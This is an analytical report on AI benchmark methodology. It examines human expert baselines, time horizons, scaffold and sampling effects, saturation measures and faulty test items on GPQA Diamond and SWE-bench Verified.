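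Wei and colleagues argued at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025 that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and models, and they proposed a checklist for future studies. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found the same problem when it gathered human scores from the literature. Some scores came from thousands of paid online workers and others from a handful of experts, and the time limits, incentives and tools also differed.

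*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks, mostly for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, addresses the same concern with specific requirements. A report should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. It should also give their scores, explain any differences between the human test and the model's test, and describe the test conditions, including the resources participants could use. If the human score is not an average, or not the same measure as the model's, the report should justify that choice. If there is no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another point of reference.

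The two Diamond baselines do well on different parts of this list.

| Requirement | GPQA's validators (81.2%) | OpenAI's experts (69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two experts per question | Number not announced |
| Qualifications | PhD, or studying for one, in the question's field | PhD |
| Recruitment | Paid specialists | Recruited by OpenAI, pay not announced |
| Same questions as the models | Some questions changed after the first expert saw them | Yes |
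| Independent of the choice of questions | No | Yes |

The last row goes beyond STREAM's wording, but it is the most important one for GPQA. The row above it is about the order of the creators' work. After the first expert answered a question, its writer could revise it, and the second expert then saw the new version. So some of the first experts' answers were to drafts that models are never tested on. An expert could have lost a point because a draft was vague, even if they would have answered the clearer final question correctly.

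GPQA's validators are well documented, but their score is biased. The score from OpenAI's experts doesn't have that bias, though very little information about them is public. A better baseline would need new experts to answer questions from the final Diamond set, each in their own field and under published conditions.

### The average expert, the best expert and a group

"Human expert level" can also mean either the average expert's score or the best expert's, even when the study is sound. The GPQA baselines are all averages, but for MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, Stanford HAI shows the best human expert's score, 88.6%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro just below it. Models can therefore look weaker on MMMU than on GPQA Diamond partly because they are compared with a much higher human baseline.

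Human scores can differ widely between individuals. The Policy Lab's collection includes two human scores for MATH, a set of competition problems. A computer science PhD student got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Either score could serve as "the human baseline", and each comes from only one person.

The virology test is more informative here because it compares the model with each expert separately. In 2025, o3 scored far above the virologists' average but still below 6% of them. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 2026, was the first frontier model to beat them all, and GPT-5.5 was the second. The comparison covers only the virologists who took part, and individual results can rest on very few answers. On another SecureBio test, about rare biological knowledge, the only person GPT-5.5 failed to beat had answered two questions.

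A group of experts should do better than its average member, though how much better depends on how the group chooses its answer. Suppose three experts each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote would score 78%, the chance that at least two of them are right. If the group always recognised the right answer when someone proposed it, it would score 97%, the chance that at least one is right. Real experts share some misconceptions, which would lower both numbers. Even so, 97% is slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 96%, so the current record does not prove that a model would beat a good team working together.

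The validators' answers can't settle that question either, because Diamond includes only questions that at least one of the two experts answered correctly. A pair that always chose the better of its two answers would therefore score 100%.

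## Why SWE-bench Verified has no measured human score

At least two groups of experts have answered the GPQA Diamond questions, but no such group exists for SWE-bench Verified. A fair comparison would give software engineers the issue and the repository, hide the tests, and score their patches the same way as a model's. No published study appears to have done this for all 500 tasks or for a sample large enough to yield a score. The 93 developers who helped build the benchmark judged whether the tasks were clear and fair and estimated how long a fix would take, but they didn't write the fixes.

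Measuring a human score would cost a modest amount. When the original SWE-bench was about six months old, a participant in an online forum suggested paying engineers $100 an hour to spend about an hour on each of 200 problems, for a total of $20,000. If the engineers solved around 80% of them, the margin of error would be 5 or 6 points either way, small enough to distinguish 80% from 95% but not from 84%. Another participant expected human experts to score well below 90% on the original benchmark, because many hidden tests depended on details of how the first developer had written the fix. OpenAI later removed many tasks with such tests, so people would probably do better on the Verified subset, but nobody has measured how much better.

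The closest thing to a human trial covered only six of the 500 tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had engineers make seven attempts in total at those six. They did this work for METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own. They wanted to know how long the fixes took and did not report a success rate, which would mean little for so few tasks.

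In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers work on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. The developers resolved about half, but they worked with an AI agent and on issues from outside the benchmark, so the result can't serve as a human baseline either.

### The baseline behind "close to 100%"

Stanford HAI nevertheless reports normalised scores for SWE-bench Verified of about 60% for 2024 and close to 100% for 2025, so it must have used some human baseline.

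The full report's list of takeaways includes the words "of meeting the human baseline" after the second figure. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has almost the same sentence without those words, and The Decoder also omitted them.

However, Stanford HAI doesn't say what the baseline is. For other tests, including GPQA Diamond and MMMU, it shows the human score next to the models' scores, but its SWE-bench chart has none. The chapter's appendix doesn't give the baseline either, and its list of works cited includes the paper that introduced GPQA but none about SWE-bench. The number may be in the data behind the charts, which Stanford HAI publishes separately.

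Dividing a raw score by its normalised score gives the baseline. The table shows the result for several raw scores that Stanford HAI could have used, taking "close to 100%" to mean between 95% and 100%. The 50.0% figure comes from *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), which lists results from the public SWE-bench leaderboard.

| Raw score | Normalised score | Implied human baseline |
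|---|---|---|
| 49.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | about 60% | about 82% |
| 50.0% (Solver, October 2024) | about 60% | about 83% |
| 71.7% (o3 preview, December 2024) | about 60% | about 120% |
| 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, as Anthropic reported it) | 95–100% | 81–85% |
| 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5, on the public leaderboard) | 95–100% | 77–81% |

The two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 differ because the model was run differently. All the rows except o3's suggest a baseline between 77% and 85%, most likely in the low eighties. This estimate is inferred from rounded numbers, and it would also be higher if a system scored higher in the last two months of 2024.

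The o3 row is impossible, since people can't solve 120% of the tasks. Stanford HAI must therefore have left o3's score out of its 2024 figure, even though OpenAI had announced it that December. It did count o3's GPQA Diamond score from the same month as a 2024 result. Including the SWE-bench Verified score would have made the headline rise during 2025 much smaller. With a baseline of 82%, the rise would have been from 87% of the human level to 99%, rather than starting from 60%.

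Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, above every baseline in the plausible range, so models probably passed 100% on this scale in April 2026. That result is hard to interpret without knowing who the humans were, or whether anyone tested them.

### Why gold patches always score 100%

The human-written gold patches all pass because the benchmark's creators used them to select the tests, so 100% should not be taken as the human score. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024) explains that the hidden tests are ones that passed once the human patch was in place, so a test that the gold patch failed would never have been included.

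A gold patch passes even when a test is unreasonable. For example, the gold patch for the scikit-learn task contains the exact warning that the hidden test requires.

The original developers also worked under much easier conditions than a model does. They could discuss the problem with the project's maintainers, write the tests alongside the fix and revise both after a review. The Django username patch changed in this way before it was merged. Because the benchmark includes only merged pull requests, it leaves out failed human attempts. If three developers had tried to fix a bug and only the third had succeeded, the dataset would contain one human attempt with a perfect score. The same kind of selection raised the expert score on GPQA Diamond, but it didn't remove every failure there.

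Even the original projects might not accept all these patches today, since maintainers who reviewed 47 of them for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) approved 68%. In any case, Stanford HAI can't have used 100% as its baseline, because the normalised scores would then equal the raw ones and the best 2025 score would have been 80.9%.

### How long the annotators expected fixes to take

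The developers who screened the tasks for OpenAI also estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduced a related benchmark that includes images, gives the estimates for the Verified tasks and for the larger sample they came from.

| Estimated time | Sample of 1,699 tasks | Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
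| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% |

Screening for quality made the benchmark considerably easier. Only 45 of the around 377 sampled tasks estimated to take more than an hour are in Verified, although OpenAI tried to keep as many as it could. Long tasks must have failed the screening more often than short ones, presumably because a big change is harder to describe fully and test fairly.

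The estimates seem to put the tasks in roughly the right order. Brand and Denain found that gold patches change an average of 5 lines of code for the quickest group, 14 for the next group and 50 for tasks estimated to take one to four hours.

Annotators estimated that about 91% of the tasks would take under an hour to fix, but they didn't estimate how often an engineer would get the fix wrong or fail a hidden test. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how engineers would score with a one-hour limit. In the two sets of longer tasks that METR used for its main study, only 286 of 558 attempts by skilled people succeeded. Those tasks take up to 30 hours, so the failure rate on Verified would probably be much lower, but it can't be assumed to be zero.

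The estimates also cast doubt on the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that people resolve about 87% of SWE-bench tasks with 15 minutes per task. The number has no reference next to it. The annotators thought only 39% of the Verified tasks, and a quarter of the larger sample, would take less than 15 minutes, even for someone who knew the code.

The figure may come from a different test. In *RefactorBench* (2025), which tests restructuring code across several files, one proficient developer attempted every task, with a five-minute limit on each, and solved 87%. The match could be a coincidence, but the SWE-bench figure can't serve as a baseline without a source.

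### Turning working times into a time horizon

METR uses human working times to measure how long a task can be before a model starts to fail, rather than whether the model beats people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts.

Kwa and colleagues first had people with relevant skills do the tasks, and recorded how long the successful attempts took. When several people had succeeded at a task, they used the geometric mean of the times, which a single very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. They then ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

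p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit estimates h, the horizon, and β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon (t = h), the expression in brackets is zero, so p is 50%.

The formula is a straight line in the log-odds used earlier for the score records. Each doubling of task length lowers the model's log-odds of success by the same amount. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.8 would have a 75% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 25% chance on a four-hour one. Its chance would be at least 80% only on tasks of about 11 minutes or less. Real models show a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

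On METR's own 170 tasks, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes. In a 2026 update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, the revised trend since 2024 is much faster, about tenfold a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other benchmarks and found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly in length.

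Unlike a normalised score, a time horizon has a unit that stays meaningful from one test to another. But it doesn't supply the missing human score, because the human times come only from people who succeeded and leave out how often people fail. A model with a one-hour horizon fails half the tasks that somebody finished in an hour, so the horizon doesn't mean the model is "as good as a human for an hour".

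### Where estimated and measured times disagree

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified to check whether the trend held on real software issues. They had no measured times for 494 of the 500 tasks, so they used the annotators' estimates. METR's summary of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), discloses this.

Each estimate is a range, so they took the geometric mean of its two ends. A task of one to four hours counted as 120 minutes, and one of 15 minutes to an hour as 30 minutes. A task of under 15 minutes counted as 3.9 minutes, which implies a lower limit of one minute.

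On this basis, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. The difference is clearest for individual models.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
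| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about 6-fold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. This may be because the time estimates for short SWE-bench Verified tasks were too low. METR timed engineers on six of the tasks. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes but took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assumed 3.9. The other two were estimated to take one to four hours and took an average of 131.6 minutes, close to the assumed 120.

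So the estimates were far too low for easy tasks and about right for hard ones. Weaker models solve mostly easy tasks, and if those tasks count as four minutes of work when they take half an hour, the models' horizons come out much too short. Stronger models also solve longer tasks, where the estimates are better, so their horizons are more accurate. This makes the improvement from weak to strong models look steeper than it was.

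Correcting the estimates isn't simple. Using the measured average would raise the estimate for the "under 15 minutes" tasks to 33 minutes, slightly longer than the 30 minutes assumed for the next group up. METR timed no tasks from that middle group, which contains more than half the benchmark. Four tasks are also a very small sample, especially since the slowest took ten times as long as the fastest.

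Some of the disagreement may reflect familiarity with the code rather than error. The annotators imagined an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code, while METR's engineers did not have that background. When METR timed people on issues from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR advises readers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

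A human score on SWE-bench Verified would depend on the same choice. With the one-hour limit proposed on the forum, METR's engineers would have run out of time on two of the four supposedly quick tasks. Django's maintainers might have finished all four, but they would be more likely to remember the original fixes.

The benchmark's tasks are now too short to measure a time horizon for the best models. Claude Opus 5 fails about 20 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 45 tasks estimated to take over an hour, it would still solve 25 of the 45, or 56%. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is therefore over an hour, and only three tasks in the benchmark are estimated to take more than four hours.

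## Run settings, sampling error and saturation

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in Anthropic's own runs and 76.8% on the public leaderboard. If the human baseline is about 82%, as Stanford HAI's numbers imply, these scores are 99% and 94% of the human level.

### Effects of the scaffold

The leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent, the bare command-line scaffold from SWE-bench's developers, while AI companies usually report scores from their own scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares the two kinds of score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in Anthropic's scaffold, a gap of 11 points. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 8 points, and Opus 4.5 had a gap of 4 points.

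Other companies' models are just as sensitive to the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. These differences don't come only from tools and prompts, because a new scaffold can also change settings such as how randomly the model picks its words.

Vals AI has run nearly all its models in mini-SWE-agent, which makes its results a useful check on the developers' numbers.

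| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% (477 tasks) | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |

For the last three models, the developer's advantage has disappeared. The table also shows that better scaffolds can't be the main cause of the jump in the 2026 record, because the score rose from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 by 15 points in Anthropic's runs and by almost 21 in those of Vals AI. The newer model didn't need more text to work with either, as both used just over a million tokens per task on average (a token is a word or part of a word). Leaked answers could still have raised the later scores, because they would help a model in any scaffold.

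A more elaborate scaffold can lower the score. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 76.2% in a tool from the company Factory. The model may have stopped too early in Codex, where runs took under two minutes per task and cost half as much as the seven-minute runs in mini-SWE-agent. Early stopping doesn't explain the lower score in Factory's tool, where runs took almost as long as in mini-SWE-agent.

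Epoch AI's February 2026 overhaul raised scores significantly, but Epoch gives no before-and-after figures. The overhaul changed the scaffold, test environments and token limits all at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### Task subsets and repeated attempts

Some developers have left out SWE-bench Verified tasks that would not run properly on their computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and later models on all 500. Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 need internet access or have software conflicts.

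Leaving out tasks could affect a model's score. GPT-5's 74.9% corresponds to about 357 solved tasks. On the full set, it would have scored about 71% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and about 76% if it had solved them all. The actual effect is probably much smaller. For 11 of Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks, at least one run on the public leaderboard had produced a passing fix, and dropping all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score by only 0.1 percentage points.

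Extra attempts make a bigger difference. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder Next, an open model from Alibaba, scores 72.4% with one attempt per task and 78.2% with two, where a task counts as solved if either attempt passes. An ordinary user doesn't have the hidden tests, so they couldn't tell which attempt had passed.

### Developers' science scores and independent ones

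GPQA Diamond needs no scaffold, but scores still depend on the run settings. In tests by Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% with its reasoning mode on and 79.5% with it off, when it wrote about a fifth as much text. An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI ran one such model, GLM-4.6, through 15 hosting services and got significantly different GPQA Diamond scores.

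Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores of eight models, each from a different developer, to find out whether developers exaggerate their scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
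| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. The Mistral score came from an outside evaluator whose results the company endorsed.

Comparing the published scores with Epoch AI's rules out large exaggerations but not small ones. Given Epoch AI's margins of error, a published score would stand out only if it were 4 to 6 points too high. Those margins include the luck of which questions are on the test, although both sets of scores come from the same 198 questions. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 0.7 points, so a small upward bias is possible. A bias of that size would be far too small to explain a 15-point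 lead over human experts.

### Conditions for models and for people

Models and people also take the tests under different conditions.

| Who | Attempts | Tools | Time or text allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on GPQA Diamond, at Vals AI | One answer | None | Top five used about 4,000 to 8,400 tokens per question |
| GPQA's non-expert validators | One answer | Unrestricted web | Spent over half an hour per question on average |
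| Models on SWE-bench Verified, at Epoch AI | One patch, with trial runs beforehand | Command line and file editors, no internet | 2 million new tokens, plus 20 million re-read from memory |
| Authors of the gold patches | Revisions after review | Anything, including colleagues' advice | No set limit |

On GPQA Diamond, both Vals AI and Epoch AI ask models to reason step by step. Epoch AI gives them no worked examples, while Vals AI uses one prompt without examples and another with five. The most important baseline comes from experts, and OpenAI has not said how much time its experts had.

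Token limits rarely hold models back on the software tasks. Epoch AI has seen models reach its limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. Models are much faster than people. Claude Opus 5 averaged under ten minutes per task at Vals AI, while OpenAI's annotators expected about 61% of the tasks to take an engineer more than 15 minutes. A score that counts only solved tasks doesn't measure this speed advantage.

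### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that its creators could have chosen, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. A score of 93% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07 / 198), or 1.8 points. On SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points for a score of 80% and 1.0 point for a score of 95%. The true value lies within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time, so a score of 93% on GPQA Diamond could reflect a true value from 89% to 97%.

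The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. By the usual convention, the gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: GPT-5 (74.9%) and Opus 4.5 (80.9%) | 6.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
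| SWE-bench Verified: Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview (93.9%) | 13.0 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified: Mythos Preview and Opus 5 (96.0%) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond: o3 preview (87.7%) and Gemini 3 Deep Think (93.8%) | 6.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-6 Astra (96.0%) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The April 2026 jump on SWE-bench Verified is far too large to be chance, but on GPQA Diamond, no record since November 2025 is clearly better than the one set that month. The current leaders are even closer together. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, a gap of half a standard error. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified ranking, the first and fifth models are 1.6 points apart, or 1.3 standard errors.

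This method is cautious because it ignores that the models took the same test. Opus 5 failed about 20 tasks and Mythos Preview about 30. If all 20 of Opus 5's failures were among Mythos Preview's 30, Opus 5 solved ten tasks that Mythos Preview couldn't, with none the other way round. Chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 500 times. If the two models failed entirely different tasks, the count would be 30 to 20, which could easily be chance. Published scores don't show how much the failures overlap, so developers would need to release results for each task.

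Running a test several times removes only part of the error. Qwen3-Coder Next scores 5.8 points higher with two attempts per task than with one. If a model solves a task with probability q, at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability q + q(1 − q), so the 5.8-point gain is the average of q(1 − q), which is also the variance of a single attempt. Dividing 0.058 by the 500 tasks and taking the square root gives a run-to-run error of 1.1 points. The full standard error of a single run is 2.0 points. Since the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the full error, the choice of tasks must contribute 1.7 points, which repeat runs cannot reduce.

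*SWE-Touch* (2026) provides a direct measure of run-to-run variation. Nine models each attempted SWE-bench Verified tasks three times, and the standard deviations of their scores ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 points.

When one model runs in two scaffolds on the same tasks, only the run-to-run error matters. If Opus 4.5 varies about as much as Qwen3-Coder Next, the difference between two of its runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 4.1-point gap between its two best-known scores is probably real. The 0.4-point gap between the leaderboard's result and Vals AI's, both from mini-SWE-agent, is well within that error.

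### The error in the human baseline

Human baselines also have a standard error, and it is usually larger than a leading model's. One reason is that the formula uses p(1 − p), which is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks as the score approaches 100%. On 198 questions, the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's experts has a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a model at 96%. The formula also leaves out chance differences in who took part, which can matter a great deal when there are only a few participants.

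Sampling error weakens the earliest claims that models had passed human experts. The finished o1 led OpenAI's experts by 7.6 points in September 2024, only 1.7 standard errors. Vals AI later measured o1 at 73.2%, four points below OpenAI's own figure, which would cut the lead to 3.5 points. The o3 preview led by 18 points that December, or 4.5 standard errors, so by then models had clearly passed this baseline.

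o3's lead over the higher baseline of 81.2% was borderline statistically significant, at 1.8 to 2.1 standard errors, depending on whether the two experts' answers to a question count as one observation or two. Gemini 3 Deep Think's 12.6-point lead in November 2025 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

For SWE-bench Verified nobody can do this calculation, because the number of people behind Stanford HAI's baseline is unknown.

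### A measure of saturation

"Saturated" is often a loose description of a test on which scores are high. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give it a numerical meaning by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions. The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues classify values of at least 0.7 as high and values of at least 0.9 as very high.

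The formula uses √n where the ordinary standard error uses n. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and with n the largest ones would have almost no error and would hardly ever count as saturated. But using √n treats the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as if there were only about 22, which raises the standard error of a 95% score from 1.0 to 4.6 points.

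The table gives the index both ways. The September 2026 scores come from Vals AI, and the 2025 GPQA Diamond scores come from the study. For March 2026, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found the top five coding models within 1.3 points of each other. The calculation for that month assumes that the top model had the record score of 80.9%.

| Test and date | First | Fifth | Index with √n | Index with n |
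|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, March 2026 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| SWE-bench Verified, September 2026 | 97.0% | 95.4% | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| GPQA Diamond, late 2025 | 87.7% | 82.9% | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond, September 2026 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Both tests were very highly saturated in September 2026 by the study's formula. Vals AI had stopped testing models of GPT-6 Astra's generation by then, but adding Artificial Analysis' score for GPT-6 Astra would lower the GPQA Diamond saturation index only to 0.95.

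With n instead of √n in the formula, SWE-bench Verified drops from "very high" to "low" saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category after this switch, although the ranking changed little. The category names are therefore only a rough guide. Even an index of 0.17 corresponds to a gap of 1.3 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

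The March 2026 row shows a more serious limitation. SWE-bench Verified had an index of 0.99 and looked saturated, yet within weeks Mythos Preview raised the record by 13 points. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where the top models are tied near the highest achievable score, from stagnation, where they are tied for some other reason and a better model could still pull ahead. The index can't be used to distinguish the two because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling. Faulty tasks make the distinction harder, because they lower the attainable ceiling (the highest score possible without luck or leaked answers) to somewhere below 100%.

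By September, even the hardest tasks on SWE-bench Verified no longer distinguished the top models from each other. Opus 4.5 solved 40% of the tasks estimated to take one to four hours and Opus 4.8 solved 74%, but September's top five models all solved between 90% and 100%.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-based benchmarks. They started with the 190 that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those with clear scoring rules, recent results and mentions in at least five reports. They then added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high.

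Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had a high saturation index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent factors in a statistical model that also included other benchmark properties. How often researchers cited a benchmark made no clear difference to its saturation once age was taken into account.

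Test set size was the other consistent factor, with larger sets less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, because a larger n makes the standard error smaller, so the same gap between the first and fifth models produces a lower index. The result supports the practical point that a larger test can detect smaller differences, but it is weaker evidence that models take longer to master large tests.

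Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public test questions and those with private ones, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. This is the most surprising finding and the least secure, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out even a large benefit. Even a solid result would not show that secrecy fails to prevent leaks, since a private test can also become saturated because models have actually learned to do the tasks.

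The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice and open-ended tests. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

### Saturation and human level

A test can saturate before or after models reach the human level.

The top models on SWE-bench Verified had probably become tied by March 2026 without reaching the human level. The top five scored between 79.6% and 80.9%, just below the implied human baseline of about 82%, though the uncertainty in that baseline is larger than the gap. Ties can also occur far below a perfect score. LiveBench, a test updated regularly to avoid leaked answers, had an index of 0.99 in Akhtar and colleagues' data with a top score of only about 79%. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) found that all but one of the writing tests were highly saturated, mostly with top scores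 well below the maximum, while the highly saturated mathematics tests all had nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar attributes the pattern in writing to matters of taste that no prompt can settle.

On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the leading models were still far apart in March 2025, even though the o3 preview had already passed both expert baselines with 87.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in fifth place, scored 78.2% with one attempt per question. The gap was 2.5 standard errors, and the saturation index was a moderate 0.63. The test could still show which models were better at answering its questions for at least several months after a model had outscored the experts.

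## Faulty test items and leaked answers

To find out why the record on SWE-bench Verified had stalled at 80.9%, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, compared with three in the original screening. Whenever one of them flagged a problem, another team checked it.

The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI judged that these faults made a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The task counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

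| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow (they demand one particular way of writing the fix) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide (they check things the issue doesn't mention) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 |

The task `pylint-4551` has a test that is too narrow. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of how the code is organised. The task is to make these diagrams use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human developer's fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If a model draws the diagrams correctly but gives its function another name, the import causes an error and the patch fails.

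The tests for the task `sympy-18199` cover more than its issue describes. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` is meant to find every number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. A short check would fix that. But the original pull request also closed two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime, and the hidden tests cover all of these changes. OpenAI's models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

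The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that were hard for o3, not of its failures. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked answers, describes it as the share of o3's failures caused by flawed tests. The auditors didn't establish that, because o3 could have failed a task with flawed tests for reasons unrelated to the flaws.

### Scores above the ceiling

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody can solve them without luck or leaked answers, and the other 418 tasks are sound, the highest score possible without either is 83.6%. That limit could be lower, because the audit skipped the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and o3 might have solved some of those using information that wasn't in the issue.

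Later models scored well above the ceiling of about 84% that seemed, in February 2026, to explain why scores had stalled at around 81%. The table shows how many of the 82 faulty tasks each model must have solved, even if it solved all 418 others.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved | Faulty tasks solved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | about 405 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 438 | 20 |
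| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 470 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 480 | 62 |
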